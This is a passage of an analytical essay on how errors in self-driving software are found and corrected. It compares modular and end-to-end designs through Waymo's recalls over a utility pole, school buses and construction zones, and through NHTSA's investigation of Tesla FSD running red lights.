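Engineers could discover this if they thought to count clips separately for busy and empty junctions. They could then record more careful drivers, give the 25 good clips more weight, or penalise rolling stops in simulation, where a program can detect them easily. A reviewer of the written function could find the decision in one list of conditions, but a reviewer of the filter would have to know the code, the drivers and the mix of junctions to work out what the company had in effect asked for.

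Testing the target behaviour isn't especially hard in either design. If a car makes 300 full stops in a row at representative junctions, engineers can be 95% confident that it rolls through fewer than 1% of such junctions. But switching off a function in a modular system leaves most of the program as it was, while retraining an end-to-end network can change how it behaves anywhere.

### A pole with a low damage score

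Waymo's recalls show how errors arise in a system with more designed structure. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could occur only when four things were true together:

- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driveable surface.
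- The perception system had given it a low damage score.
- It was in the car's intended path, for example while the car was pulling over.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo doesn't explain how the planner uses damage scores. Presumably they help a car to avoid braking hard for a plastic bag. In a simple planner, the cost of a possible collision might be

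cost = p × s

where p is the probability of hitting the object and s is its damage score. If a pole should score 1,000 but scores 1, the planner charges as much for certainly hitting it as it should charge for a one-in-a-thousand chance. An engineer could read the planner's cost function and find nothing wrong with it, because the mistaken judgement about harm comes from perception.

The designed interface helped Waymo identify the wrong number, a low damage score for utility poles, but the company learned of the error from a crash. *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), a post on a blog about autonomous-vehicle safety, raises the question of how that score could have passed peer review, simulation and road testing. The post also includes speculation that the car could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that the fault appeared only when the car pulled over.

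Waymo's four conditions fit this guess, because a hard edge on the map or a bin next to the pole would have kept the car away despite the bad score. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so other parts of the system may have hidden the error for a long time.

Waymo changed the software and the map in all 672 cars, finishing 16 days after the crash. Either change might have prevented this collision. But a new edge on the map helps only where someone drew it, while better handling of poles should also help where the map is wrong.

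### Stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. Both goals are reasonable, and for some time they caused no known conflict.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a software release, dated 20 August 2025, that used a new method to predict what other road users intended to do. After Waymo deployed it widely in mid-September, some cars stopped for a school bus, classified themselves as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

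The features meant to keep cars out of the way already existed, but they now received different predictions. Suppose a car moves aside when the predicted chance that a bus is about to pull out is above 50%. If the old method gave 30% for a bus loading children and the new one gives 60%, the car now moves aside, although nobody changed the rule. The new method could still be better on average across all vehicles. Waymo hasn't published the real numbers or said whether it retrained a network or replaced it.

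Waymo traced the first known case of the fault to 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October while studying an increase in the number of cars passing school buses. NHTSA opened its own investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October after media reports. Waymo then corrected the priorities so that getting out of the way no longer ranked above staying stopped for the bus. It installed the update between 5 and 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault.

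Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses. The Austin school district, Austin ISD, complained that five of the violations it had recorded came after Waymo's letter of 5 November, which had assured the district that software updates were in place. In one of the five, a student was still in the road. Waymo did not finish installing the update until 17 November, so some of those cars may not have had it. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it had developed a suitable fix and whether it planned a recall.

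That explanation can't cover violations in 2026. One of them had a quite different cause, which the National Transportation Safety Board describes in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account. On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and asked a remote worker whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. This time the car had stopped correctly and asked a sensible question, but a person gave it the wrong answer. (Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so a network that imitated the traffic there would have learned to do likewise.)

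Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the board later added a 25 March incident to its investigation. Phil Koopman had already concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully fixed the problem.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. NHTSA will investigate their causes. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo told Reuters that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since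 March 2026.

These statements are compatible. Twelve citations in about seven weeks of autumn 2025, followed by none from April to early November, would suggest a real improvement, even allowing for the long summer holiday. But a car receives a citation only if a camera or an officer catches the violation. The count of incidents since the fix is also hard to interpret without knowing how many stopped school buses the cars met.

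It seems clear that correcting the priorities wasn't enough to keep the cars stopped. The cars also have to recognise the bus's signals, and in uncertain cases they rely on a remote worker to confirm the signals.

### Why repairing one part can upset another

Supporters of modular design hope that engineers can find the faulty part, repair it and leave the rest alone. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Google researchers led by D. Sculley, explains that this often fails when parts learn from data, because later parts adapt to what earlier parts produce, including their mistakes. The paper calls this problem "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

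Suppose perception places every vehicle e metres farther away than it is. The planner's engineers notice that the car stops too close to others, so they add a margin of m metres to the gap they want, t. The real gap is then

t + m − e

When e and m both equal 2, the two errors cancel and the car stops where it should. If the perception team then corrects its error, e becomes zero. Perception is more accurate, but the car stops two metres too early everywhere.

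A comment in the code may explain a margin that an engineer wrote by hand, but if the planner learned the margin from data, it may exist without anyone knowing. A part can learn this kind of hidden adjustment even without joint training, whenever a team fits it to the output of another part. Sculley and colleagues warned that a chain of such adjustments can leave a team unable to improve the system, because improving any single part makes the whole worse.

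The school-bus recall is similar, since a change to prediction disrupted a feature that depended on it. To prevent this, engineers have to test the whole car after changing one part, and perhaps adjust the later parts again. That adds back much of the work that modules were supposed to save. Modules still helped with the diagnosis. Waymo could identify which change had triggered which feature, and its engineers found the connection within about six weeks of the first known case.

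### Changing a ranking

Several of Waymo's corrections changed which of two goals took priority. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. Then, on 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into freeway lanes under active construction.

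Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to cars "inappropriately prioritizing" other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The remedy, which applied to 3,871 vehicles, improves recognition of construction zones and gives them higher priority.

One hazard's rank is hard to correct in isolation, because moving it up moves another hazard down. A car that now avoids cones more firmly may be less likely to cross them to escape a stopped lorry, so engineers have to check the old cases as well as the new ones. Waymo also made its cars slow down when they detect a possible construction zone, which should limit the harm if the new ranking is wrong somewhere.

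A company can take interim measures before it has a correction, as Waymo did in a recall over flooding. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that detected a flooded lane they might not be able to drive through, but only slowed down. The response was wrong even though detection had worked. Waymo was still developing the remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall, but it had already tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps.

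A company that can't yet correct how its car weighs a flooded road can temporarily keep the car away from flooded roads, whether the system is end-to-end or modular. The company must know which situations to avoid, and passengers lose the service in those situations.

### What retraining can disturb

In a monolithic network, there is no boundary that could keep a repair local. Suppose engineers train the network on a new example, x′, because it drove badly there. To a first approximation, one training step changes its output in some other situation, x, by

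−η × ℓ′ × [∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)]

Here f is the network's output, η is the step size, and ℓ′ is the slope of the loss at the new example. Each ∇f lists how strongly the output in that situation responds to each weight. The product in brackets is large when the outputs in the two situations depend on many of the same weights in the same way. It is zero only when the two outputs depend on none of the same weights or when the shared weights' contributions cancel.

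An end-to-end driving network uses some of the same weights in different situations, so training it on one situation can change how it drives in others. Clips of one unusual lorry can help it handle other lorries, but extra clips of full stops at stop signs might also make the car stop at junctions where it only has to give way. Engineers can reduce these side effects by mixing old examples with the new ones or updating the weights in smaller steps, but both slow the correction.

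Research experiments show that a new objective can make a driving model's overall result worse. UniAD's driving score fell by about a tenth when researchers replaced imitation of the driver's speed with several scored criteria, and it recovered only after they redesigned the planning module. Driving models that write out their reasoning scored less than a point lower after further training with rewards. Neither experiment corrected a car already in service.

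An average can also hide new failures. Suppose a network fails 100 of 10,000 test scenes before an update and 80 after it. The update may have repaired 60 scenes and broken 40 that used to work. Passengers who regularly ride through one of those 40 will find the update worse, and any of the 40 could be more dangerous than the 60 it repaired.

Engineers can compare the network before and after retraining scene by scene, as programmers rerun old tests after changing code. They may never be able to release an update if they refuse every new failure, but to accept some they have to decide which ones. That requires writing down part of what they want, even though the network learned to drive from examples. A pipeline with large learned modules needs the same comparison, because retraining can also disturb behaviour within each module.

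### Tesla's red lights

The most important open case about Tesla began on 7 October 2025, with NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). FSD is Tesla's driver-assistance system, which the driver must supervise at all times. The investigation covers an estimated 2.9 million cars and started from 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most reports concerned cars that ran red lights or moved into opposing lanes. NHTSA included versions labelled "Beta" and the newer "Supervised" versions, so the investigation isn't limited to end-to-end training.

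Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since taken action there, but doesn't describe it. A note on a map would correct one junction, while retraining on clips from Joppa might also help at similar junctions, or cause problems at others. Tesla could check for these effects by testing the car at junctions with the same layout, before and after the change.

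By December, the regulator had 62 complaints, 14 crash-related reports and 4 media reports, some of which may describe the same events. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla to describe every related change to the system, the reason for it, and any expected or actual reduction in violations. An outsider would need roughly this information to judge whether a correction worked.

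For each crash, NHTSA also wanted a timeline of how the system classified the traffic signals, whether the classifications were correct, whether they conflicted with the map, and the car's planned action. These questions suit a modular pipeline. Engineers may be able to answer them for Tesla's network using auxiliary outputs. If the system recorded a green light when the light was red, engineers would have good reason to suspect perception. If it recorded red and the car drove on, they would learn less, because the plan may not depend on that output.

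Tesla needed more time to reply. In January 2026, it told the regulator that 8,313 records still required manual review, because a search for words that describe traffic violations had also returned many unrelated items. NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline to 23 February. In March, Electrek described the case as one of three concurrent federal investigations of FSD. UA.News' *NHTSA considers Tesla robotaxi school-zone speeding petition* still mentioned the case in October 2026 but reported no outcome.

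One of the other investigations gives a rough measure of how well a correction worked. NHTSA was investigating how FSD performs in glare, fog and other poor visibility, and moved to a more detailed engineering analysis after counting nine crashes. According to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*, Tesla's update to address the problem might have prevented only three of the nine. Nine crashes are too few to estimate a success rate, but a fix that would not have prevented most of the crashes that prompted it is unlikely to be complete.

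In October 2026, NHTSA also began reviewing a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). The review isn't yet a formal investigation, and the evidence is thin so far, with the regulator counting three videos and four incidents. If the claim is true, a written limit on the car's speed could correct most of the speeding, provided that the car can determine when a school zone is active.

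### How these cases came to light

These cases became public through a crash, a social-media post, a complaint or a company's own monitoring, so they are not a random sample. Recall records omit mistakes that engineers corrected before release and mistakes that nobody noticed. They also include failures that don't seem to come from a wrong goal. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, for example, concerns a car that touched a pickup being towed backwards after the software wrongly predicted the pickup's motion, which looks like an error of fact rather than of values.

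The time each correction took says little about the design either.

| Waymo recall | First known event | Update complete in all cars | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility pole | 21 May 2024 | 6 June 2024 | 16 |
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 56 |
| Construction zones | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 79 |

The pole case was the quickest, but a crash is hard to overlook, and the company could see at once which object the car had hit. With the school buses, it took part of the 56 days to notice a pattern. The table also stops at the date of installation, and the school bus violations continued well after that.

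Comparing Waymo with Tesla is harder still. Waymo owns its few thousand cars and can examine and update all of them. Tesla's investigation covers millions of cars whose drivers are supposed to intervene, so many of the network's mistakes never become incidents. Waymo also supplies the descriptions of its own faults, and it rarely specifies in its recall reports whether a faulty rule was written or learned.

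The rolling stop shows that a goal can be explicit and easy to inspect but still unacceptable to the regulator. The school-bus recall shows that changing one part can make an old, separate feature misbehave. These cases don't show how often either problem occurs, or whether an end-to-end system would have needed fewer corrections.

Researchers could test that more directly in simulation. They could plant the same mistake, such as rolling through empty junctions, in a modular and a monolithic system, and give each system to engineers who don't know what is wrong. They could then measure how long the engineers take to find the mistake, how often it returns after the repair, and how many scenes that used to work no longer do.
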